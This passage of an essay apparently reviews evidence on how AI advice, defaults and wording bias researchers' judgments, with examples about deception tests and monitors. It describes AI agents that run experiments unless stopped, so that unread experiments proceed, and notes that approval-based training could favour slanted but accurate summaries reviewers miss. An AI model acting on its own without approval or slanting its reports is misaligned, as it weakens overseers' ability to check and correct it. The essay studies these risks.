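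Memo A also gives this kind of verdict when it calls the remaining risk "low", since readers can't tell from that word or the test result what probability the model estimated. Judging faces in a few seconds is very different from evaluating a safety test, but if researchers respond similarly, the effect of "low" will depend on what they already believe.

Suppose researchers take an AI system's one-word risk estimate to mean "at most 10%" and move halfway to 10% if their own estimate is higher. A researcher who starts at 30% will end up at 20%. One who starts at 1% will stay there, even if the system's own estimate was 9%, because the word gives them no reason to reconsider.

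Team members may also disagree about what "low" means. Budescu and colleagues describe an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everyone interprets a probability word the same way. A team could agree that the risk is low and release the model without discovering that one member means 1% and another means 20%.

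## Do AI recommendations work as defaults?

AI research advice often proposes what to do next as well as describing risks. Suppose an AI agent finishes a round of tests on a deception detector and tells the researcher that it will start experiment A at three o'clock unless she stops it. Experiment A is then a true default. If the agent instead writes "we recommend A" and waits for an answer, A is only a suggestion.

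Most research on true defaults does not involve AI, and experiments on AI advice mostly test suggested options rather than true defaults. How much the older research applies to AI advice depends on why people keep defaults.

### Why people keep defaults

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three explanations for default effects. Keeping a default takes less effort than comparing the alternatives and switching. People may also read the default as an endorsement by whoever set it. And a default can become the reference point for judging the alternatives, so that switching feels like giving something up. More than one of these can operate at once.

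The reference point is the least obvious of the three. Suppose a deception test scores each answer and flags those above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it might catch 188 of 200 deceptive answers and wrongly flag 50 honest ones. At 0.7, it might catch 176 and wrongly flag 10. If an AI system has already put 0.5 in the settings file, switching to 0.7 means catching 12 fewer deceptive answers. If it has put in 0.7, switching to 0.5 means wrongly flagging 40 more honest ones. A researcher who minds losses more than she values gains could keep whichever threshold the AI system chose.

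A suggested option saves less effort than a default because adopting it takes a step, although accepting an AI system's plan is still easier than designing one. The suggestion is also an explicit endorsement, and it may become the reference point if the researcher starts with it and asks what is wrong with it. AI recommendations should therefore behave rather like defaults if default effects come mainly from endorsement and reference points, and less like them if the effects come mainly from effort.

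### How large are default effects?

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 results from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. Each study compared opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice. The average effect was *d* = 0.68. In the studies of yes-or-no choices, uptake was 27 percentage points higher on average when people had to opt out.

That is the difference between a default in favor of an option and a default against it. The analysis left out comparisons with a forced choice, in which nothing happens until the person decides. If the two defaults have equal and opposite effects, each shifts choices by only about 14 points relative to a forced choice.

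The effect of defaults also varies a great deal. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significant in the wrong direction. The 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83 is for the average effect, so a designer should expect a wider range for individual defaults. If the studies are weighted about equally, an interval of that width implies that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.58. Roughly a third of defaults would have an effect below 0.1 or above 1.3.

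To find out which account matters most, two coders rated how strongly each study's design triggered each one. Defaults had larger effects when they looked more like endorsements (*d* rose by 0.32 for each point on a scale from 0 to 2) or more like the status quo (0.31). Effort made no detectable difference.

This finding seems to support the idea that AI recommendations work like defaults, since a recommendation is an endorsement. But the coders were guessing at participants' thoughts from descriptions of the studies, and they agreed only moderately with each other. Few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out, so an effect of effort would have been hard to detect. Outside the laboratory, that effort can vary greatly. Chile, for example, first let people opt out of organ donation with a checkbox, then required a notarized statement.

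*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports that defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial one or none when they had longer. A researcher who approves an experiment between meetings may therefore be more likely to keep a default than one who spends a month choosing a project.

### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change to how a choice is set up that steers people without removing any options. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined 447 effects of nudges of all kinds and found an average effect size of *d* = 0.43. It also found moderate publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

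Maier, Bartos and colleagues (2022) replied that the publication bias was the main finding, and that appropriately correcting for it left no evidence that nudges work. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), their corrected average effect was 0.04, and another team's was −0.01.

Replication Index, a blog on research methods, objects that both corrections behind these averages assume the true effects of nudges follow a bell curve. A bell curve centered near zero has about as many negative effects as positive ones, but 91% of the observed effects were positive, so the corrections imply that researchers left many negative results unpublished. The same data would also fit if most nudges had small positive effects, a few had large ones, and hardly any backfired. The published results alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

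The blog then averages only the nudges with positive effects, and gets 0.26 from one model and 0.44 from the other. These figures are less reassuring than they sound, because somebody designing a nudge doesn't know in advance whether its effect will be positive. If nudges were as likely to backfire as to work, and their effects had a standard deviation of 0.5, the ones with positive effects would still average 0.40.

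None of these averages is a good estimate for defaults, which are a much narrower category. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies of defaults and estimated that eight with larger effects had gone unpublished. Adding them raised the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80, but such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. It is reasonable to believe that defaults often have large effects, but not to expect a new default to have an effect of 27 points.

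### "You should call for police help"

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment on how AI systems phrase their recommendations. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose whether to send medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

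One group decided without AI. The other four saw advice from a language model, GPT-2, in one of two styles. The prescriptive version read "our model thinks you should call for police help", or recommended medical help instead. The descriptive version read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or showed no flag. In each style, one of the two groups got advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

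The table gives odds ratios, first for clinicians and then for non-experts. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Group | Participants | Police for African-American men | Police for Muslim men | Police when the AI suggested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 102 / 108 | 0.84 / 1.10 | 0.85 / 0.73 | |
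| Prescriptive, unbiased | 87 / 114 | 0.72 / 0.89 | 0.98 / 1.07 | 2.74 / 2.87 |
| Prescriptive, biased | 90 / 103 | 1.54 / 1.55 | 1.49 / 1.72 | 2.82 / 3.82 |
| Descriptive, unbiased | 80 / 94 | 0.99 / 1.14 | 1.01 / 0.78 | 1.57 / 1.18 |
| Descriptive, biased | 79 / 97 | 1.12 / 1.02 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.87 / 0.99 |

Without AI, participants showed no detectable bias. Both clinicians and non-clinicians called the police significantly more often for African-American and Muslim men when they read the biased model's recommendations, but not when they saw only its flags.

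Adam and colleagues analyzed each group separately, but a significant result in one group and none in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. The published intervals allow a rough comparison of the two biased groups. For Muslim men, the styles differ, with a *p*-value of about 0.03 among clinicians and 0.003 among non-experts. For African-American men, the evidence is weaker, with *p*-values of about 0.25 and 0.07. The evidence is stronger for the last column, where people followed the biased model much less when it only flagged a risk (*p* < 0.001 for both clinicians and non-experts).

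Clinicians also followed the unbiased model less when it used the descriptive style, which only flagged a risk, with an odds ratio of 1.57 instead of 2.74. If 30% of them would have called the police without a suggestion, a ratio of 2.74 would raise that to 54% and a ratio of 1.57 to 40%. This difference could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.07), but the drop among non-experts, from 2.87 to 1.18, is clearer. We can't tell from the experiment how much good advice people lost this way, because the cases had no correct answers. The unbiased model suggested calling the police equally often for each group of men, but its suggestions could still have been wrong.

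The two styles differed in more than phrasing. Participants in the prescriptive groups saw a recommendation on every call, while those in the descriptive groups saw nothing when the model favored medical help. The instructions, though, made it easy to infer "call the police" from a flag for violence, so it is striking that leaving that inference to the reader made so much difference.

GPT-2 was already an old model when the experiment ran in 2021. Its age hardly affects how people read the sentence "you should call for police help", which any model could produce. It matters more for trust, because people who have since used much better systems may follow both styles more readily. The result is evidence about readers in 2021, not about what a current model would recommend.

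### How much of a recommendation gets through?

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products, and paid a bonus that depended on how the chosen portfolio did in a simulation. Participants first made an allocation on their own. They then saw it next to an AI recommendation and entered a final allocation, which could be a compromise between the two. The final column started with all zeros, so keeping the first choice took as much typing as copying the AI's, and neither was a default.

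Half of the participants got an aggressive recommendation and half a conservative one. The researchers placed every portfolio on a line that runs from the conservative recommendation at 0 to the aggressive one at 1. If *r*ᴬ and *r*ᶜ are the two recommended lists of eleven weights, a portfolio *p* has the position

*a*(*p*) = (*r*ᴬ − *r*ᶜ) · (*p* − *r*ᶜ) / |*r*ᴬ − *r*ᶜ|².

People who saw the aggressive recommendation ended up with more aggressive portfolios than people who saw the conservative one. After adjusting for people's first choices, the gap between the groups was about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). This figure compares randomly assigned groups, so unlike a weight of advice, it can't be produced by people having second thoughts about their first choice.

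Four out of five participants changed their allocation after seeing the recommendation. Those who changed it moved about halfway toward the recommendation on average.

Some participants also read a short explanation of the recommended portfolio. Pass-through was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it, which is not a significant difference (*p* = 0.18). The data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 4 percentage points to an increase of about 22, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations affect pass-through.

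OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo produced the aggressive recommendation and its GPT-4o produced the conservative one, both from the same table of products. Participants who saw the aggressive advice took on more risk for higher expected returns, but the trade-off between the two did not detectably improve. How much risk people took with their pensions therefore depended partly on which model's advice they saw.

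The result also depended on luck, because the researchers asked each model for a portfolio 100 times and used its most common answer, which GPT-4o gave only 16 times. An AI system that recommends experiment A might recommend B if asked again, but someone reading a memo that recommends A can't tell this from the memo.

### Labels that the software has already marked

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) came closer to testing a true default. Its 410 participants labeled excerpts from community conversations. In the main task, the excerpts came from discussions of COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, and the 20 possible labels included mistrust and the influence of family and friends. Five people labeled each excerpt. Some worked without help, some saw a list of GPT-4's labels under the text, and others saw those labels already highlighted on the form.

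Without help, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When they could see GPT-4's suggestions, that share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. Agreement still rose when people were told that the suggestions came from an AI.

Highlighting mainly affected unanimity. All five annotators agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone, at least 28% when they saw a list, and 38% when the labels were highlighted. Most of the increase came from seeing a suggestion at all, and highlighting, the more default-like format, added at most ten points. A highlighted label is a true default only if it counts when the annotator does nothing; otherwise it is a very prominent suggestion.

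GPT-4's suggestions changed what the data seemed to show. Annotators who saw them found 19 excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while unaided annotators found four. Agreeing with GPT-4 was not necessarily a mistake, since the labels were subjective and annotators working alone often disagreed with one another.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better than it was. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels with F1, which equals 1 when a model's labels match the reference labels perfectly. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 when the reference labels came from unaided annotators and 0.79 when they came from annotators who had seen its suggestions, although GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases.

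An alignment team could repeat this error when testing a monitor, a model that looks for deceptive answers. If researchers decide which answers were deceptive by reviewing the monitor's verdicts, and then score the monitor against those decisions, its accuracy will look higher than it is because its verdicts influenced the decisions. The 200 planted answers behind memos A and B avoid this problem, since the team knew which ones were deceptive before any model judged them.

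### After the AI has gone

A recommendation could affect later decisions made without it. Building on the hotline experiment, Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making a biased system's errors after it stops advising them. Participants classified pictures of supposed tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. A fictitious AI always mislabeled samples with one particular 40/60 mix of colors and labeled the rest correctly.

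The table shows how often people misclassified those samples in the two experiments that had a second phase, with 199 and 197 participants.

| Help in the first and second phase | Errors in the first phase | Errors in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then none | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: none in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then none | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: none, then AI | 7% | 37% |

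People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistakes without it, although in experiment 2 the error rate fell by about half. Practicing alone beforehand did not protect them, and neither did noticing mistakes in the AI's advice, which 81% of the participants in experiment 3 did.

Some of this could be sensible learning. A person who sees a mostly reliable system give the same label to every sample of a certain kind may conclude that she has misunderstood the rule. Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but the unaided phase came directly after the assisted one, so the experiments can't show that the influence lasts even a day. A researcher who has used an AI system's threshold on one project might carry it over to the next, but we can't infer that from experiments in which people sorted pictures for a few minutes.

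The experiments also complicate the lesson of the hotline study. The AI's labels were descriptive in form, since "positive" describes a sample without naming an action. People followed them anyway, probably because the label already answered the question they faced. Descriptive advice may leave people freer only when they still have to decide what to do with the description.

### A conversation that moved no money

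*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports no detectable effect of AI advice on how much people chose to donate. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. On average, they chose to give £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was significant, even though participants rated the AI as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers.

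This is only weak evidence that the AI had no effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in donations between AI advice and no advice runs from a £10 drop to a £1 rise.

The AI also put little pressure on people in any one direction. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, it named an amount only 64% of the time, and those amounts averaged £36.70. It affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of the conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

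The donation result does little to contradict the pension experiment. Suppose that whenever the AI named an amount, people who would otherwise have given £30.40 moved 37% of the way toward £36.70, where 37% is the figure from the pension experiment. Average donations would then rise by about £1.50, but an experiment of this size would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it were about £8 or more.

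The form of the advice may matter. When a researcher talks through her options with a chatbot, it may encourage the plan she already had, whereas a memo recommends the same experiment to every reader.

### Baselines, thresholds and next experiments

In alignment work, a suggestion can become a default without anyone deciding that it should. For example, an AI system might suggest a baseline (the method that researchers compare a new one against) in a research plan. If the system then writes that baseline into the code that runs every later test, it stays there unless somebody changes it.

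The choice of baseline can change how good a result looks. If a new training method reduces deceptive answers from 10% to 4%, it removes 60% of them compared with no training. If a simple existing method already reduces the rate to 5%, the new one removes only a fifth of the remaining deceptive answers. Both comparisons are accurate, but a researcher who accepts the comparison with no training may never see the other one.

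Thresholds are more like pension portfolios, because people can settle on a number in between. If two teams' AI systems suggest thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, and 37% of the difference carries over into the teams' choices, their thresholds will end up about 0.07 apart just because they asked different systems. No study has shown that the 37% figure holds for alignment researchers, who may have firmer views about thresholds than employees have about investment products, or weaker ones if the test is new.

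When AI agents recommend experiments, the default for unanswered proposals could matter more than any wording. Suppose agents propose 20 experiments a day, and a researcher has two hours to read proposals that take 15 minutes each. She reads eight and rejects two. If the agents wait for approval, six experiments run. If they go ahead unless she stops them, 18 run, including 12 she hasn't read. The proposals and her judgment are the same in both cases.

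## Are alignment researchers protected by expertise?

Most people in the experiments so far had no special knowledge of what they were judging. Experts in other fields have usually been little better than other people at resisting the influence of wording, and some were more certain of their answers. The clinicians in the hotline experiment, for instance, followed a biased AI's recommendations much as non-experts did. An alignment researcher may still expect a memo's wording not to sway her, because she knows how deception tests work and has read many overconfident papers.

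### Doctors, lawyers and estate agents

*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982) describes an experiment in which 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read each treatment's results as chances of living and others as chances of dying. In all three groups, surgery was substantially more attractive when the figures described survival. The experiment also varied whether people knew which treatment was which, but only the comparison of living with dying tests equivalence framing, because identifying the treatments changes the information as well as the wording.

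Lawyers have faced a stricter test, in which the number they saw carried no information. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes two experiments about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. In the first, practicing judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read the case, the relevant law and a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, which the instructions said was a random number. In the second, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the experimenters had loaded to give three or nine. Of these junior lawyers, 79% described the number as irrelevant to their decision. In both experiments, people who saw the higher number gave longer sentences.

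*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a related experiment in which judges heard a sentencing demand from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who considered 12 months. The demands were 22 months apart, so about 36% of the difference carried over into the sentences, the same share as in the wheel of fortune experiment, whose participants were not experts.

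*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), the original report of the dice experiment, concludes that neither expertise nor experience reduced the effect. It also reports that arguments against the defendant came to mind more easily after a high demand, and offers this as the mechanism. If the same happens with risk estimates, a researcher who reads "9%" would think of more ways for a model to deceive people than one who reads "3%", and she would think her final estimate rested on those reasons. According to Englich, experienced judges in the court experiments were as biased as junior lawyers but much more certain of their judgments.

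Estate agents also seem to have been unaware that altered listing prices influenced them. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes a study in which the prices influenced agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience as heavily as they influenced undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgment. A listing price is usually some guide to a house's value, so using it was not necessarily a mistake. The denial is more worrying, because people who don't know that a number has influenced them can't judge whether it influenced them too much.

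These are individual studies, and researchers may have been more likely to publish the striking ones. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarizes a meta-analysis of legal anchoring that combined 93 effects from 29 studies with 8,549 participants. The average effect was *d* = 0.58 between people who saw a number and people who saw none, and 0.91 between people who saw a high number and people who saw a low one. Correcting for publication bias lowered these figures to about 0.40 and 0.62.

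The meta-analysis also allows a comparison of legal professionals, a group that included some law students, with lay people:

| Comparison | Lay people, *d* | Professionals, *d* |
|---|---|---|
| A number or no number | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| A high or a low number | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Professionals anchored less in both rows, but neither difference was statistically significant. If the averages are right, legal training gives some protection, removing between a tenth and a quarter of the effect, but leaves most of the effect in place.

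### Does practice in criticism help?

Philosophers are a closer comparison to researchers than judges are, because they too learn to look for flaws in arguments, while a judge's training is mostly in applying law. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers and other academics a version of the disease problem and some trolley problems, in which saving several people means letting or making one person die. The wording of the disease problem and the order of the trolley problems affected the philosophers about as much as the other academics.

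The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who reported expertise on these very questions, familiarity with framing effects or a stable opinion beforehand. Moral puzzles have no agreed answers, so wording may affect judgments about them more than it affects how people interpret a test result. But a researcher deciding whether a method deserves another year of work faces much the same kind of question.

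Enjoying hard thinking doesn't seem to protect people from anchoring either. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, which records replication attempts, lists one from 2024 by Röseler and colleagues. They found anchoring again, but its size didn't depend on whether people were warned about it or how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. FORRT classes the outcome as mixed.

The best evidence that expertise protects researchers comes from a study of computer scientists doing peer review, a task they do regularly. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) asked 108 researchers to review a paper for a mock conference. All had recently published in a computer science field and had, or were working toward, a PhD. The paper was fake, and an animated graph showed its main result. In the full animation, the paper's method raised a rating from 2.21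 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. In one of the study's two conditions, a "technical error" froze the graph at an early frame, where the rating rose only to 2.23.

The control group saw the working animation from the start. The experimental group scored the paper with the frozen graph, then learned of the error, saw the animation and could revise their scores. If reviewers anchor on their first scores, the revised scores should stay below the control group's.

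Liu and colleagues measured the difference with a statistic called *A*, the probability that a randomly chosen control score is higher than a randomly chosen experimental score, counting each tie as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Score | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the results | *A* = 0.64 (*p* = 0.01) | *A* = 0.49 (*p* = 0.61) |
| Overall | *A* = 0.59 (*p* = 0.06) | *A* = 0.50 (*p* = 0.61) |

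The gap closed completely, but with 108 people the uncertainty is large. If the groups were equal in size, a rough 95% interval for the 0.49 runs from 0.38 to 0.60, so reviewers could have kept more than half of the original 0.14 gap without the experiment detecting it.

The correction was also unusually clear. Reviewers saw better data, had no reason to blame the authors for the mistake and could tell which part of their review was out of date. A researcher who has read memo A gets no such signal, because nothing in the memo is wrong. The trial is good evidence that researchers can abandon a first impression when the evidence behind it changes, but it doesn't show whether they can do so when only the wording was slanted.

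### When will machines do every job?

AI researchers have given very different forecasts when asked similar questions about their own field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which the research project AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every occupation.

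The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2047 and the second by 2116. In the survey a year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164. The later survey moved both dates earlier but left a gap of 69 years between them.

The two questions are not logically equivalent, so this is not equivalence framing in the strict sense. But an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation, so for any year *t*,

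P(every occupation by *t*) ≥ P(every task by *t*).

The occupation date should therefore be earlier or the same, but it was decades later. The survey question was about whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, so a lasting preference for human priests or nursery teachers shouldn't explain the gap.

Another difference is that researchers who forecast full automation of occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded them of specific obstacles. Different people answered each version, so the gap doesn't show that any one researcher held contradictory beliefs. It does show that the survey could have reported either date as "what AI researchers expect", depending on which question it asked. Much has happened in AI since 2023, and both dates may be badly wrong, but that doesn't explain why they differ.

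Publishing papers on machine learning gives a person little practice in forecasting the labor market, so the result is not exactly a failure of expertise. Alignment researchers have just as little practice to draw on when an AI system asks or tells them about a risk that nobody has yet been able to observe.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies gave experts AI-written advice in their own field and tracked its effect on their thinking. In May 2026 Requarth, who writes about AI tools in science, pointed out that nobody had yet run such a study. He would most like to see one that follows scientists as they use AI in their own discipline and looks for changes in their thinking that they hadn't noticed.

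Requarth wants it because spotting errors and noticing influence are different skills. A neuroscientist reading AI comments on her grant proposal can tell when the science is wrong, but it is harder for her to notice that the comments have changed which problems seem worth thinking about. She could reject every suggestion and still end up working on a different question. Memo B might have this effect on an alignment researcher by listing "improve the test first" as an option. She could decide against it and still spend the next week thinking about the cases the test misses.

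He accepts that science may attract people who resist influence better than average, but he thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who claims to be an exception. That seems fair. The existing studies make it unlikely that researchers are immune, but we can't tell from them whether researchers are affected nearly as much as other people or only a tenth as much.

Knowing how AI works may not protect researchers either. Requarth describes a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer law school admission questions. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance and less accurate in judging it.

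Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to let people check the work of AI systems that know more than they do. The closest experiment on people overseeing AI used lay evaluators. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) hired 106 British freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave a probability for each option, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and revised their probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right.

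Half of the participants also received research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. Participants with these questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people who spent 20 minutes researching each answer did no better than if they had accepted every one.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". On a single question, it can be reasonable to trust an answer more after finding no evidence against it. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research would turn up evidence against half of all wrong answers and no right ones. If a search finds no such evidence, the chance rises to about 86%.

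But it can't be sound across all the wrong answers. In this example, research would expose half of them, so average confidence in the wrong answers would fall from 75% to 43%. More generally, people who weigh their evidence correctly should become less confident, on average, in false claims. These participants became more confident, which suggests that they either looked for support or gave too much weight to finding it.

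GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and another possible explanation is that a quick search misleads people on those questions. Participants did respond to the truth to some extent, since their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so the experiment can't show that seeing it first caused the problem. Recchia and colleagues also didn't vary the wording. They caution that the bias may be weaker among experts or when answers are easier to check.

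Questioning the model at greater length may not help. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people without it. On the factual questions, participants' conversations averaged 4.5 turns when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, but the pattern is consistent with participants answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy gives no protection where an AI system knows more than its reader.

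### Can alignment researchers learn from their mistakes?

Doctors and estate agents eventually find out about some of their mistakes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that alignment researchers often can't. They examine what could go wrong if AI agents did most alignment research honestly but not always well.

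They divide research into crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Writing the code for an experiment is fairly crisp, while deciding what the experiment implies is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

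Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can safely release a powerful AI system just to see whether it causes serious harm, so researchers test substitutes, such as its honesty in a controlled evaluation.
2. Someone must judge how much those results reveal about the system's behavior in the real world.
3. Someone must also combine the results into a safety assessment, an overall judgment of how likely the system is to be safe.
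4. Both judgments are hard to check, so they will contain errors that reviewers miss.
5. Other sciences correct such errors over time, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anybody finds the mistake.

The third step is harder than it looks. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive, and three tests each clear every honest model and wrongly clear 10% of deceptive ones. If the tests fail independently, a model that passes all three has about a 0.025% chance of being deceptive. If they all fail on the same models, the second and third tests add nothing and the chance is about 2.4%, nearly a hundred times as high. A memo could truthfully describe the model as having passed "three tests" or "three tests that the same agent wrote from the same examples", but a reader of the first description is more likely to multiply the error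 rates as if the tests were independent.

Bowkis and colleagues identify the judgments that wording could influence most, although their paper doesn't study framing and is an argument rather than an experiment. They list choosing between research directions among the fuzzy tasks that are hard to check. They also note that AI agents doing apparently crisp work make many small decisions, including how to present results, that affect the larger judgments people make later. Training on human approval could make this worse, since it favors errors that human reviewers don't catch, which would plausibly include slanted but accurate summaries.

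The experiments on experts only partly fit the idea that feedback protects people. Estate agents learn what houses sell for, but they still anchored on false listing prices. Reviewers rarely find out whether a score was right, yet Liu and colleagues detected no anchoring among them. Feedback may do more to limit the damage from anchoring than to prevent it, since an agent who sets a price too high will find that nobody buys the house.

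Alignment research also varies in how easily people can evaluate it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes work that aims to improve a clear numerical measure, work that resembles normal science, and conceptual work that people can evaluate only by thinking about it. He thinks much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, so he is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues. He worries about the conceptual work, where he thinks people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. If he is right, wording should have less effect on a researcher comparing two training runs than on one deciding whether honesty in tests is a good sign of honesty elsewhere.

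### When a benchmark decides

Chen and colleagues designed their study of automated alignment researchers so that a benchmark decides whether a method works. They present this as an answer to Bowkis and colleagues, who warn of the danger of automating tasks that people judge badly.

For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(score − original score) / (1 − original score).

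They then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that achieved 80%, 80% and 0% would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general ability. They used a benchmark that the agents never saw to test whether the improvement carried over.

These scores don't depend on how an agent described its method, so calling it "promising" or "a modest extension of earlier work" would have made no difference. The agents also had to finish the paper describing a method before seeing its results, so they couldn't adjust the explanation afterwards.

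Wording can still matter before and after scoring. People chose which failures to study and which benchmarks to trust. These choices mattered, because methods that agents developed against only one benchmark did not generalize. People also have to decide what the scores mean. For example, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own ideas in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well.

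In the study's opening summary, Chen and colleagues say this suggests that current agents "may not need guidance from experienced researchers". They later explain that the comparison tests only the effect of who chose the starting point. It doesn't test whether human ideas help, because all the runs began by reading the same human-written literature. The scores are as precise as any in alignment research, but a laboratory deciding how many people to hire would be relying on the summary's vague description of them.

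### Time, colleagues and the original data

Unlike most participants in these experiments, alignment researchers can often wait before deciding, and anchoring fades with time. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) describes two preregistered follow-ups to anchoring experiments, one on people's expectations of a recession. An average of 8.8 days after people saw the anchors, the anchors still produced a difference of 4.7 percentage points in their expectations. The effect was significantly smaller than at first, but a difference of that size would matter to a team that considers a 5% risk too high. Waiting also helps only if the researcher reconsiders. If she has spent those nine days on the experiment that the memo recommended, she now has other reasons to continue.

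Time pressure removes some of the protection that expertise gives. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied slightly more on AI under a countdown, although that may have been reasonable. An alignment team with a release date faces a milder form of this pressure.

Colleagues can help if they don't all start from the same text. Liu and colleagues describe studies of grant reviewing in which discussion greatly reduced disagreement. They also describe an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious reviewers. Agreement reached in this way may be no more accurate than the first opinion. However, a randomized trial at ICML, a large machine learning conference, found no evidence of herding in reviewers' discussions.

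Disagreement within a team may be a useful sign. *Combined anchoring* (2021) describes a preregistered experiment in which 475 German law students saw sentencing recommendations from both the prosecution and the defense. Both recommendations had an influence, but the results best fit the explanation that each influenced different people. A team whose members have read opposing memos could therefore reach a sensible average even though each person is anchored on one side. Its members would still have differences to discuss, unlike a team that has read only memo A.

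Access to the original data is probably the strongest protection, but only for questions that the data can answer. The judges had the whole case file, but no case file contains the correct length of a sentence. A researcher with memo A can open the 12 deceptive answers that the test missed. If 11 of them are about the model's own abilities, she learns that the test is weak on the subject she may care about most, which she couldn't have learned from "94%" or "missed 12". Reading 12 answers takes a few minutes, but when agents produce hundreds of results a week, she has to choose which ones to open, probably based on their summaries.

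## How far can phrasing be neutral?

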